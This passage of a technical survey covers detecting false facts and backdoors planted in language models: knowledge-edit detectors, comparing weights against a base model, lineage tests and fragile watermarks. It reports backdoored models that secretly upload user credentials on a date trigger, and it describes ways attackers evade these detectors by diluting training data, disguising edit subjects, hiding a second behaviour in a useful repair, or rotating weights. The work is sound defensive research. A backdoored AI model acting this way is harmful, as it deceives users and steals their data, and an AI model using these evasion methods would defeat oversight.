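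The probe was trained on other falsehoods planted in the same model, which someone checking a suspect file would not have. The checker could plant some, but a probe trained on them might not recognise the attacker's. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on that. Documents written in a different style might not leave the same sign.

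### Unusual confidence in edited facts

A simpler sign is that the model is too sure of the planted answer, because knowledge edits often overfit. Models are usually less certain of ordinary facts, which they learn from many texts that phrase them differently. An unedited model might give Paris a probability of 60% and divide the rest among other continuations, while an edited one might give Rome 99%.

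In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef and other researchers built a detector based on this difference. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using two collections of facts, CounterFact and the question-answering set zsRE. Their editing methods were ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, a relative of MEND designed to combine the changes for many facts.

In each of the 16 settings, they attempted 1,000 edits and kept only those where the planted answer ranked first on a reworded prompt, which left between 127 and 878 edits per setting. They made each ROME and MEND edit on a fresh copy of the model, whereas with MEMIT and MALMEN they put all 1,000 edits into one model.

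For each fact, the detector receives the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. It uses AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision rules, each trained with extra weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. The researchers trained it on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts per setting.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall and precision (the share of flagged facts that had been edited). The same procedure scored between 46 and 50 on the models before editing, which is about what guessing would achieve.

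| Editor | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

Edits made with MEND and MALMEN, which use trained networks to work out the weight changes, were generally harder to detect. The researchers suggest this is because these methods mainly change the last few layers, while ROME and MEMIT change middle layers. MEND also made the models more confident about facts it had not edited, so high confidence no longer distinguished the edited ones. MALMEN raised confidence only slightly. With either method, no straight boundary separated the hidden states of edited and unedited facts.

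For some of these edits, using the probabilities alone worked better than combining them with the hidden states. On MEND's CounterFact edits to GPT-J, dropping the hidden states raised the F1 score from 59.4 to 76.5. The probability-only version found 96% of the edited facts, but more than a third of the facts it flagged were unedited.

A checker doesn't know which facts an attacker edited, but can make practice edits to a public base model and train the detector on those. The researchers tried this by training on edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and testing on edited versions that other people had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Performance fell only slightly. For example, the F1 score on zsRE for ROME edits to GPT-2 XL was about 95 instead of 96.6.

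They then ran a harder test, training the detector on one collection of facts and testing it on the other. ROME scores stayed between 83 and 91, and MEMIT scores between 70 and 77. MALMEN scores were 62 to 64 when the detector was trained on CounterFact and tested on zsRE, but only 26 for GPT-J and 7 for GPT-2 XL in the other direction.

In all these tests, the detector was trained on the same editing method it was tested on. Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier on GPT-2 XL and found that it detected ROME and MEMIT edits accurately but generalized poorly to methods outside its training data. An attacker could therefore make detection much harder by choosing an unusual editing method. *Has this Fact been Edited?* also left fine-tuning for later work, so its results don't apply to falsehoods planted by fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

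### Telling harmful edits from useful ones

Even if a detector correctly flagged an edit, a user would not know whether the edit was an honest update. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, tried to classify edits by purpose. They assembled 1,432 examples in six groups: factual updates, misinformation, offensive content, bias, misleading advice about behaviour, and facts left unedited. They used three editing methods to make the edits in four models, then trained eight classifiers on the results. Five classifiers used the models' hidden states. The other three used the question and the model's answer, and two of these also used the token probabilities.

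The average F1 score was 0.745 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even the best classifier was wrong about 14% of the time. Factual updates were the easiest group to identify. Unedited facts were the hardest, because the classifiers tended to label them as edited. This would produce many false alarms on a real model, where nearly every fact is unedited.

The scores may also reflect subject matter more than editing. A classifier given only the words of the question and answer scored between 0.72 and 0.82, not far below the best result of 0.86. Much of the harmful material, such as insults or advice on committing tax fraud, was recognisable from its wording. A wrong date or drug dose has no distinctive wording, so this kind of classifier would probably be much worse at recognising it.

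### Finding the right question

Every method so far works only if the checker asks about the altered fact. EditScope might narrow the choice of questions by suggesting the planted answer, but only if the checker already knows which matrix to examine. Otherwise the checker has to guess, and a random question is very unlikely to be about the altered fact.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, proved a limit on such guessing for edits designed to change the answer to a single prompt, called the trigger, which the attacker chooses. Such an edit takes effect only if the hidden state of the user's prompt points in almost the same direction as the trigger's hidden state. With the setting used in their experiments, the two directions must be within about 6 degrees of each other.

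How often that happens by chance depends on how many dimensions the directions can vary in. On a flat circle, a random direction falls within 6 degrees of a given one about 1 time in 30. In three dimensions it happens about 1 time in 400, and the chance keeps shrinking as dimensions are added. Sutton and colleagues use a measure called intrinsic dimension, written n, to describe how widely a model's hidden states are spread. n is usually far smaller than the number of entries in a hidden state.

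Suppose the attacker picks the trigger at random from a large set of possible prompts, and the checker tries one fixed prompt. Let c be the chance that the checker's prompt activates the edit. If the attacker picked two triggers independently, both would be close enough to the checker's prompt with probability c². They would then also lie within about 12 degrees of each other. If p is the probability that two random triggers are that close, c² can't be larger than p:

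```
c² ≤ p
n  = −1 − log₂ p              definition of intrinsic dimension
c  ≤ √p = 2^(−(1 + n)/2)
```

Every two additional dimensions halve the upper limit on c. At an intrinsic dimension of 19, the checker's chance is at most 1 in 1,024, and at 39 it is at most about 1 in a million. The same limit applies if the trigger is fixed and the checker draws prompts at random.

Sutton and colleagues tested this with 1,000 edits from each of two collections of facts, in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, which has a different design. When they placed an edit in the middle or later layers, almost none of the other prompts in the collection activated it. The guarantee is weaker in early layers because the intrinsic dimension is lower there.

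But ordinary users will rarely trigger an edit that a checker can't trigger by accident. Such an edit suits an attacker who can control what a particular user or program types. Someone who wants to mislead the public needs the falsehood to appear in answers to many different wordings of a question, as one planted with ROME does. A checker can then trigger it with a question about the right subject and property, without knowing the exact prompt.

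Standard benchmarks seldom contain that question. Mao and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B four general tests before and after planting misinformation with ROME, averaging over five edits:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 62.2% | 61.1% |
| NaturalQuestions (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2% | 83.9% |

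The mathematics score looks too high for a model of this size, so that row deserves little weight. The other scores fell by only about one percentage point, and edits that planted bias or unsafe content also had little effect on scores. PoisonGPT's toxicity score was nearly unchanged too. On a test with 10,000 questions, one new wrong answer lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice.

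The same study found much larger changes on questions chosen to check for side effects. After ROME edits, Llama 3 gave its earlier answer to only 42% of questions whose answers should have stayed the same. Unlike the questions in a general benchmark, these were probably about subjects or properties close to the edited ones. A checker may therefore notice signs of an edit by asking about related facts, even without asking about the edited fact itself.

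### The cost of asking about everything

Could a checker simply ask about every known fact? A model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Suppose the model has eight billion weights, each question and its answer take 30 tokens, and the checker has 100 million questions. A modern data-centre processor might sustain 200 trillion operations a second on this work:

```
8 billion × 2 × 30              =  480 billion operations per question
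480 billion × 100 million       =  4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations
4.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁴)         =  240,000 seconds, or about 67 hours
```

At $3 an hour for the processor, this would cost about $200. Asking each question in five wordings would raise the cost to $1,000, or nearly $9,000 for a model with 70 billion weights. These are rough figures, but a careful organisation could probably afford the computing for a model it planned to rely on.

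Sorting the answers would be much harder. If the model gets 30% of the questions wrong without any tampering, the checker has 30 million wrong answers to examine, and perhaps only one is planted. The detector from *Has this Fact been Edited?* could rank them by how likely they seem to have been edited. But its best result, for ROME edits to GPT-J, implies a false-positive rate of about 1.4%, assuming the test contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. At that rate, 30 million ordinary errors would still produce about 420,000 false alarms.

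A list of facts also has gaps. It may not include last month's news, the correct dose of an uncommon drug or the safe settings for a piece of software. An attacker could choose to plant a falsehood about one of these topics because few people would have a reference answer to check it against.

Comparing independent models could reduce both problems. The checker would put each question to the suspect model and to several models from other makers, then look first at questions on which the other models agree and the suspect model confidently gives a different answer. This would often filter out ordinary mistakes about obscure facts, because the other models' answers would differ or have low confidence. The questions would not need an answer key, so a program could write them from any collection of documents. *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, presents a tool that generates question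 sets from Wikipedia to measure the side effects of changing a model. A checker could adapt that approach to ask about topics related to a suspicious answer.

No published study seems to have tested this on edited models, and the method has some weaknesses. Models from different makers are trained on much of the same web text, so they can give the same wrong answer and make a suspect's correct answer look false. If the suspect has newer training data, its answers will differ from those of older models on recent events, where planted falsehoods are also hardest to distinguish from real knowledge. If none of the other models has learned a fact, their answers can't show that the suspect's is false. The method would work best for facts that are well known but seldom checked, and a person would still have to look up the right answer wherever the models' answers differed.

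## Comparing a suspect model with its base model

A checker who has the base model of a suspect model can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed, and so doesn't need to guess which fact to ask about. Image examiners rarely have the original of a disputed photograph, but they may have the camera that supposedly took it, or other pictures from that camera, to use as a reference.

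### The fingerprint of a camera sensor

The pixels on an image sensor differ slightly in how well they turn light into an electrical signal, so every sensor adds its own weak, noise-like pattern to every picture it takes. According to Fridrich (2009), this pattern survives compression and filtering.

*Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise* (Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, 2006) describes how to use a sensor's fixed noise pattern to identify which camera took a picture. The examiner collects many pictures from one camera and subtracts a smoothed copy of each from the original, which removes most of the scene and leaves the noise. Averaging the results cancels most of the random noise, which changes from picture to picture, and leaves the fixed pattern. The examiner then extracts the noise from the disputed picture and measures how well it correlates with that pattern.

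Suppose a row has eight pixels. The examiner multiplies the two numbers at each pixel and adds up the products in each half:

```
                        Left half           Right half
Camera's pattern        1  -1  -1   1       1   1  -1  -1
Noise in the picture    2  -1   0   1      -1   2   1   0
Product                 2   1   0   1      -1   2  -1   0
Sum                     4                   0
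```

The left half matches the camera and the right half doesn't, so someone may have pasted the right half in from elsewhere. A real test needs far more pixels, because with so few, random noise could easily produce a match or a mismatch.

In *Determining digital image origin using sensor imperfections* (2005), Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan used the method to match several thousand pictures to the right camera out of nine without a mistake, even though two of the cameras were the same model. In *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, they then applied it to parts of a picture, treating a region that lacks the camera's noise pattern as forged. Chen, Fridrich and colleagues developed statistical tests for doing this in small regions in *Imaging sensor noise as digital X-ray for revealing forgeries* (2007).

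The examiner never sees the camera's noise pattern directly and has to estimate it. A forger can also estimate it and add it to a picture from another camera. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen tried to expose such forgeries in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*.

### Subtracting the weights

Someone checking a language model can do better, because the published base model is an exact list of numbers with no random noise to average away. The checker can subtract each of its weights from the corresponding weight in the suspect model.

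If the suspect model is an unchanged copy, every difference is zero. If its only change is one ROME edit, the differences are zero except in one weight matrix, where they form a matrix of rank one. In the two-by-two example, this rank-one matrix is ΔW, with rows (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0).

If the attacker saved the edited model in bfloat16, rounding makes each change in the matrix slightly too large or too small. These errors add many weak patterns to the single strong one. For a matrix the size of GPT-J's, with typical weights around 0.02, a rough estimate puts the singular value of the strongest weak pattern at about 0.01. An edit with a singular value of 1 would be about a hundred times stronger. To count the edited facts, the checker would count only the singular values that are clearly larger than the rest.

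A single changed matrix with one strong pattern is hard to explain as ordinary training. LoRA fine-tuning also makes low-rank changes, but usually to many matrices and with a higher rank. If a model was uploaded as an exact copy, subtracting the base model's weights shows whether someone altered it. The checker still has to find out which fact changed and whether the new version is false.

### Recovering the edited subject

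Sun and colleagues developed a method, KSTER, for reading the edited fact from the difference between the two models. They were studying a privacy risk. If a company edits a model to remove someone's phone number and publishes both versions, an attacker could use the difference to find out what was removed. They point out that auditors can also use KSTER to check what an edit was for.

KSTER works because the difference contains the subject's key, k. Every row of ROME's change is a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹, so multiplying the change by C cancels C⁻¹ and leaves rows that point along the key. With the earlier values, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal:

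```
First row of ΔW              (0.4, 1.6)
First row of ΔW × C          (0.4 × 4, 1.6 × 1)  =  (1.6, 1.6)
Subject's key                (1, 1)
```

The checker can't turn a key back into a name, so the next step is to try a list of candidate names. For each one, the checker puts the name into a general-purpose sentence, runs the base model and records the key at the last token of the name. The candidate whose key points in nearly the same direction as the recovered row is probably the edited subject. This table gives the cosine similarity for three candidates:

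| Candidate's key | Similarity to the row of ΔW | Similarity after multiplying by C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the true subject | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| (1, 3) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| (1, 0) | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Without the multiplication, the checker would have picked the wrong subject.

The general-purpose sentence doesn't have to resemble the attacker's. When Sun and colleagues put the same names into ten different sentences, the keys for each name hardly changed, because the model's attention was mostly on the name. The checker also doesn't need the attacker's copy of C. For MEMIT edits, an estimate from 100 samples of ordinary text worked about as well as one from 100,000.

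If the attacker edited several facts together, the difference contains a mixture of their keys. KSTER then measures how much of each candidate's key can be built from the recovered rows. For AlphaEdit, it skips the multiplication by C and compares only the part of each key that lies in the directions AlphaEdit can change.

The researchers tested KSTER on batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits, with a list of 2,000 candidate subjects. On Llama 3 8B Instruct with CounterFact facts, it found 99% to 100% of the edited subjects for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The next table gives results for 100 edits, in percent, for KSTER and for a simpler method that compares only the two models' next-token probabilities.

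| Model | MEMIT, from weights | MEMIT, from probabilities | AlphaEdit, from weights | AlphaEdit, from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95 | 88 | 96 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 68 | 99 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94 | 59 | 95 | 51 |

AlphaEdit, which defeated EditScope, is no harder to analyse than MEMIT once the checker has the base model. For single ROME edits, KSTER found the subject every time, but the test covered only five edits for each combination of model and set of facts.

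All of these tests assume that the true subject is on the list, but the list can be long. Recall fell by no more than three percentage points when Sun and colleagues expanded it to ten million names, which is more than the number of articles in English Wikipedia. A list of public names would still miss a new drug or a private person, and KSTER would then rank some other name first. A poor match for the top candidate might be a sign that the real subject is missing.

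### Recovering the relation

A checker who knows that someone edited a fact about a musician still has to work out whether it concerns the musician's citizenship, instrument or record label. KSTER looks for the question that the suspect model answers with much more certainty than the base model does.

It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the base model gives four countries a 25% chance each of being the musician's home. The entropy is then 2 bits. If the edited model gives one country 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. KSTER divides the fall in entropy by the entropy that remains:

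```
                 Before    After    Score
Citizenship      2.00      0.24     (2.00 − 0.24) / 0.24  =  7.3
Record label     2.00      1.50     (2.00 − 1.50) / 1.50  =  0.3
```

The researchers gave KSTER 1,000 candidate sentence patterns, again including the true one. In tests on 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, KSTER ranked the true pattern first for 51% of CounterFact facts and in the top 20 for 94%. On zsRE, whose facts are phrased as questions, the figures were 33% and 76%. Expanding the list to 10,000 patterns lowered the top-20 figures by no more than two percentage points.

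Some of the misses would still help a checker. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, the true pattern was about where the band was created. It ranked 17th, behind other patterns about places, such as the location of the band's headquarters. A checker who asked both models those higher-ranked questions would soon notice that something about the band's location had changed.

This nearly solves the problem of finding the right question, which is very hard for a checker who has only the suspect file. The checker now has about 20 questions to ask instead of 100 million, and can put each one to both models. The base model's answer is often the fact that the attacker replaced. But an honest update would leave the same kind of trace, so someone still has to look up which answer is true.

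Sun and colleagues also developed a way for the person making an edit to disguise its subject. On batches of 100 MEMIT edits, it moved the true subjects from an average rank of 51, almost the best possible, to 394 out of 2,000, and the edits still worked. The edited file still differs from the base model's, so comparing the two still shows that the model was changed.

### Edits hidden in honest fine-tuning

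Sun and colleagues tested models that differed from the original only by knowledge edits. But an attacker could fine-tune a model for some useful purpose and also plant a falsehood in it. Subtracting the base model's weights would then show large differences in many matrices, nearly all of them from the legitimate fine-tuning. The edit might still stand out as an unusually strong pattern in one matrix, or the fine-tuning might hide it.

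Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, looked for hidden behaviour in differences of this kind. In each layer, they subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for two matrices, the last in the attention step and the last in the feed-forward block. They split each difference into patterns and kept the columns of the 20 strongest, which are the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the layer's output.

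Their program then monitors the model in use. For each of these directions, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's hidden states so far, and it flags any conversation that falls outside this range. Ordinary conversations sometimes fall outside it too, but less often as the program sees more of them. If all conversations come from the same mix, the newest of n has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the false-positive rate is at most about 2,560/n, or 1% after 256,000 conversations.

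The main test used models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. These models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan used two large collections of real and simulated chats as the normal traffic.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered responses flagged | False positives on normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
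| LoRA, four of five triggers | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, fifth trigger | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three triggers | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The fifth trigger probably scored low because its words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic. Repeating the test with other words gave a much better result.

The study didn't test planted facts, but its method could in principle detect them. A monitor that watched the column from a ROME edit should react when a user asks about the edited subject. This wouldn't help a hub check a model before anyone uses it.

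Zhong and Raghunathan ran large numbers of stored conversations through a model and read the ones with the most extreme similarities. On a model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of these conversations were about Harry Potter, so the method revealed the changed topic without anyone naming it first. On Qwen 2.5, the method pointed to emoji, which the model used in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

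But it can miss topics that make up a small part of the training. Political content accounted for roughly 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet no direction's description mentioned politics. One false fact in a broad fine-tune would be a much smaller share. The extreme examples also can't reveal a false fact if none of the stored conversations mentions its subject.

### Traces of narrow training

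Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning a model on documents about a single false claim shifts its activations slightly toward the claim's topic, even when it processes unrelated text.

Researchers ran the base and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. They subtracted the base model's middle-layer hidden states from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences, then translated the average into words. One method finds the tokens that the model most closely associates with the average difference. For a model trained on false baking advice, these included "Culinary" and "masterful". Another method adds a multiple of the average difference to the model's hidden states while it generates text. When the baking model was altered this way and asked for a joke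 about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for making cakes.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had been trained on synthetic documents to plant false facts. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the difference data and could send five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its base model. It then described the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second agent received no difference data but could use 50 prompts. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

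| Agent | Broad aim identified (grade 2 or more) | Details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With difference data, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Without difference data, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

For a planted fact, a grade of 2 means the agent named the topic, such as cake baking, but may not have found the false temperature. Knowing the topic would still help a checker, who could then ask the model detailed questions about baking.

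In tests with five false facts in each of two models, the agent did about equally well when the reference was the version from before chat training, which meant the difference also included all of the honest chat training. The narrow training came last in that experiment. Chat training by itself left little or no readable trace.

Mixing the false documents with unrelated text largely removes the trace. Minder and colleagues think that the model overfits to what all its training documents have in common, and that ordinary web pages make the documents less alike. Adding one web page for every ten false documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The dilution also weakened the falsehood in one of the three small models they tested, and had less effect on the other two.

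An attacker could defeat this test without knowing about it. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of web pages simply as part of their training method. A readable trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

### Comparison with an honest fine-tune

Another way to account for the changes that honest training makes to a model is to repeat that training without the poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor into models that carry out software tasks by running commands. Once the system date reached 2026, these models did the requested task but also uploaded the user's credentials without mentioning it. The researchers trained each poisoned model on about 9,000 ordinary conversations and altered copies of them, and a benign model on the ordinary conversations alone.

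They then measured how far each model had moved from the base, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It compares the spread of values in two sets of weights. A statistic of 0.04 means that, at the point of greatest disagreement, the share of weights below a certain value differs by four percentage points. This table gives the largest statistic for any matrix:

| Model | Benign | Poisoned | Ratio | Ratio after equal training |
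|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The last column matters because the poisoned models had twice as much data and so trained for about twice as many steps. Comparing them halfway through training, after the same number of steps as the benign models, reduced the gap but didn't close it.

This is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one benign model of each size, so they couldn't tell how much two benign runs would differ. They suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but the larger model's ratio falls below that after equal training. A checker would also need the suspect model's benign training data and settings, which its maker may not publish or may misstate.

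A planted fact would probably be harder to find this way. Half of the poisoned training data contained the malicious command, while a ROME edit changes the weights of one matrix only slightly and would barely affect their overall spread. The statistic also ignores each weight's position, which KSTER depends on.

### A second behaviour in a useful repair

*A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, November 2026) showed that a checker should not trust a change just because it is small and clearly improves the model.

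The experiment started from a published repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, written by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The repair changes 130,188 weights, 0.016% of the total, and makes the model much better at mathematics. Mendoza-Smith found different values for the same weights. These values kept the improvement but also made the model begin its output with a harmless marker phrase whenever the prompt contained a certain tag.

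| Version | Correct on MATH-500, a mathematics test |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 7.7% |
| Honest repair | 51.5% |
| Repair with the added behaviour | 50.5% |

On a separate set of instructions, the marker appeared for 94.7% of the 283 prompts with the tag and for none of the same prompts without it. Three more runs of the procedure gave similar results, so the first result was not due to chance.

A recipient who subtracted the base model's weights would find changes in exactly the same places as in the honest repair, and the mathematics test would confirm the promised benefit. Neither check would reveal the marker. Mendoza-Smith added a phrase rather than a false fact, but a falsehood about one subject also appears only with certain prompts. A checker can use the comparison to decide which weights to investigate, but not to show that a change does only what its maker promised.

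### Finding the right base model

All these comparisons require the right base model, but a model's description page may name the wrong one or none. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found no recorded parent for more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face. Lineage tests are meant to identify the parent from the model's weights.

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays far closer to its parent than to any independently trained model. modelDNA samples weights from the same positions in each file and calculates their cosine similarity. A heavily compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool also compares the largest singular values, the small vectors that rescale each layer's numbers, and how the spread of the weights varies from layer to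 layer.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent model. It picked the right parent from eight candidates every time and gave no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. It needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might fill 15 gigabytes, so a hub could run it on every upload.

These tests can identify the base model a suspect model came from, but they won't reveal the edit that planted a false fact. In a matrix like GPT-J's, a rank-one edit with a singular value of 1 would lower the similarity to the original matrix only to about 0.99998. modelDNA mislabelled one lightly fine-tuned model as a quantized copy because its similarity to its parent was 0.9998.

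A similarity score is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer measurements from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measure, so 0.927 was strikingly high. Huawei denied that it had built its model from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet before a neutral party could repeat it.

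Other tests check more narrowly how two models are related. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) removes the structure that training creates in any model of a given design and compares what remains. In experiments on small networks and GPT-2, the resulting scores completely separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independently trained models. The scores also separated these descendants from distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's answers without inheriting its weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses singular values and the directions of the patterns to distinguish models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series.

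A high similarity between two models doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third model from the same family to find out. Suppose each model had only two weights, and two developers separately fine-tuned a parent at (0, 0), producing models at (3, 0) and (0, 3). The directions from the parent to its two children are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are (−3, 0) and (−3, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The parent is the model from which the directions to the other two are least similar. This works because separate fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights in unrelated directions.

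Merged models have several parents, and most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights. modelDNA can therefore estimate the proportions by finding the mixture that best fits the sampled weights. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the published recipe. A checker could subtract the same mixture from the suspect and examine the remainder, but only after guessing which models were merged.

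An attacker can defeat most of modelDNA's measurements by reordering or rotating the weights in a way that doesn't change the model's answers, although the singular values stay the same. The tool also can't match models that have gained or lost layers. For example, it reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

### When the base is missing or suspect

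If the base model is no longer on the hub, the checker may still find it in its maker's other releases or get a copy from someone who saved one. If not, the checker can try to reconstruct it from other models fine-tuned from the same base, much as an image examiner estimates a camera sensor's noise pattern from many pictures.

The simplest way to estimate the base model from several models fine-tuned from it is to average their weights. If the models' changes point in unrelated directions and are about the same size, the average of nine models is a third as far from the base as each model is. Taking the most common value for each weight might work better, since rounding often leaves a large share of a fine-tuned model's weights identical to the original's. Neither method would remove changes that all the models share, such as those from similar chat training. No one seems to have published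 a test of either method for finding knowledge edits.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried detection without the base model, using the strongest patterns in the fine-tuned weights. The results ranged from perfect detection on some models to little better than chance on others, so someone checking a single suspect file wouldn't know which to expect.

A base model that already contains the falsehood is a worse problem, because subtracting it from the suspect model cancels the falsehood out. If a developer had fine-tuned PoisonGPT and openly named it as the base, comparing the two models would show only the developer's own changes. The checker therefore has to trace the model's lineage back to a release they have independent reason to trust.

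If someone altered the base after its release, older copies would still have the original weights, and older descendants would have been fine-tuned from them. Subtracting the suspect base from several of these descendants would leave different fine-tuning changes, but every difference would also contain the edit with its signs reversed. If the maker planted the falsehood before the first release, every copy and descendant would inherit it. The checker would then have no clean version to subtract and would have to rely on blind detection.

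## Fragile watermarks and digital signatures

A model's maker can prepare for tampering before release by hiding a fragile watermark in the weights or signing the file. Image specialists worked on both ideas first, and their early watermarks show how fragile watermarks work and how forgers can get around them.

### Check values hidden in pictures

In a grey-scale picture, each pixel is usually an eight-bit number from 0 to 255. Changing the lowest bit alters the brightness by one step, which nobody can see, so that bit can carry other information. Walton proposed using it for a checksum in the 1995 article *Image Authentication for a Slippery New Age*. A program adds up the numbers formed by the upper seven bits of the pixels, then writes the total into the lowest bits of pixels along a secret path. Anyone who knows the path can repeat the sum and compare it with the stored total.

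Rey and Dugelay (2002), in *A Survey of Watermarking Algorithms for Image Authentication*, describe a version that does this separately for each block of eight by eight pixels, so a failed check also shows where the change is. It multiplies each pixel by a secret number before adding, because a forger could otherwise swap two pixels without changing the total. Here is the calculation for a block of only four pixels:

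```
Pixel                            100   103    57   200
Upper seven bits, as a number     50    51    28   100
Secret multiplier                  3     5     2     7
Product                          150   255    56   700

Sum = 1161     Remainder after dividing by 16 = 9, or 1001 in binary

Pixel with its check bit         101   102    56   201
```

Suppose a forger changes the third marked pixel from 56 to 90. Its upper bits now form 45, the sum becomes 1195, and the remainder becomes 11, or 1011 in binary. The lowest bits still hold 1001, so the block fails the check.

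A four-bit check would miss about one change in 16 by chance. A full block has room for 64 bits, which makes an accidental match extremely unlikely. The program also encrypts the sum before storing it, so a forger without the key can't write a new valid one.

*A Review of Fragile Image Watermarks* (Lin and Delp, 2001) covers two other early schemes, both of which reveal a hidden black-and-white logo. In Yeung and Mintzer's scheme, secret tables assign a 0 or a 1 to every possible pixel value. The program slightly adjusts each pixel to a value whose table entry matches the corresponding dot of the logo. An examiner who has the tables can display the logo, which looks damaged wherever someone has changed the picture. Wong's scheme uses a hash, a short number calculated from data so that practically any change to the data gives a different number. The program hashes the picture, its dimensions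 and a key, and uses the result to set the lowest bits of the pixels.

The tables are the weak point of Yeung and Mintzer's scheme. A forger who knows the logo can rule out many possible entries. *Efficient Oracle Attacks on Yeung-Mintzer and Variant Authentication Schemes* describes a way to recover the tables using one marked picture and a verifier that answers only yes or no. The attacker changes one pixel, submits the picture, notes the answer and repeats until only two possibilities remain.

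### Reusing valid blocks

If each block of a picture carries its own independent check, a forger may not need the key. Holliman and Memon (2000), in *Counterfeiting attacks on oblivious block-wise independent invisible watermarking schemes*, showed how to transfer a valid mark to a different picture. The forger collects pictures marked with the same key, cuts them into blocks, and assembles a new picture by choosing for each place the valid block that looks most like what they want there. Every block passes its check, although nobody marked the new picture as a whole.

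If the check depends on a block's position, a forger has fewer blocks to choose from, but a forger with 1,000 marked pictures still has 1,000 valid blocks for each position. Rey and Dugelay point out that a forger can make a simple forgery with just two pictures by swapping blocks from the same position.

Storing each block's origin inside the block fixes this. *New fragile authentication watermark for images* embeds a picture's index number in its blocks, so a mosaic of blocks from different pictures contains mismatched numbers. *Security of fragile authentication watermarks with localization* adapts Wong's scheme so that each block's hidden logo holds the block's number, the picture's number or time, and the author's identity. The logo also has a special symmetry that an examiner uses to check the block's content. The examiner can therefore recognise an intact block in the wrong place.

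A mosaic of model weights would be harder to make, because the forger would need valid blocks whose numbers happened to together produce a particular edit, and genuine checkpoints are very unlikely to contain them. But a forger could copy a whole matrix from an old release into a new one, so marks on weights also need to record the release and position.

### Marks stored in the weights

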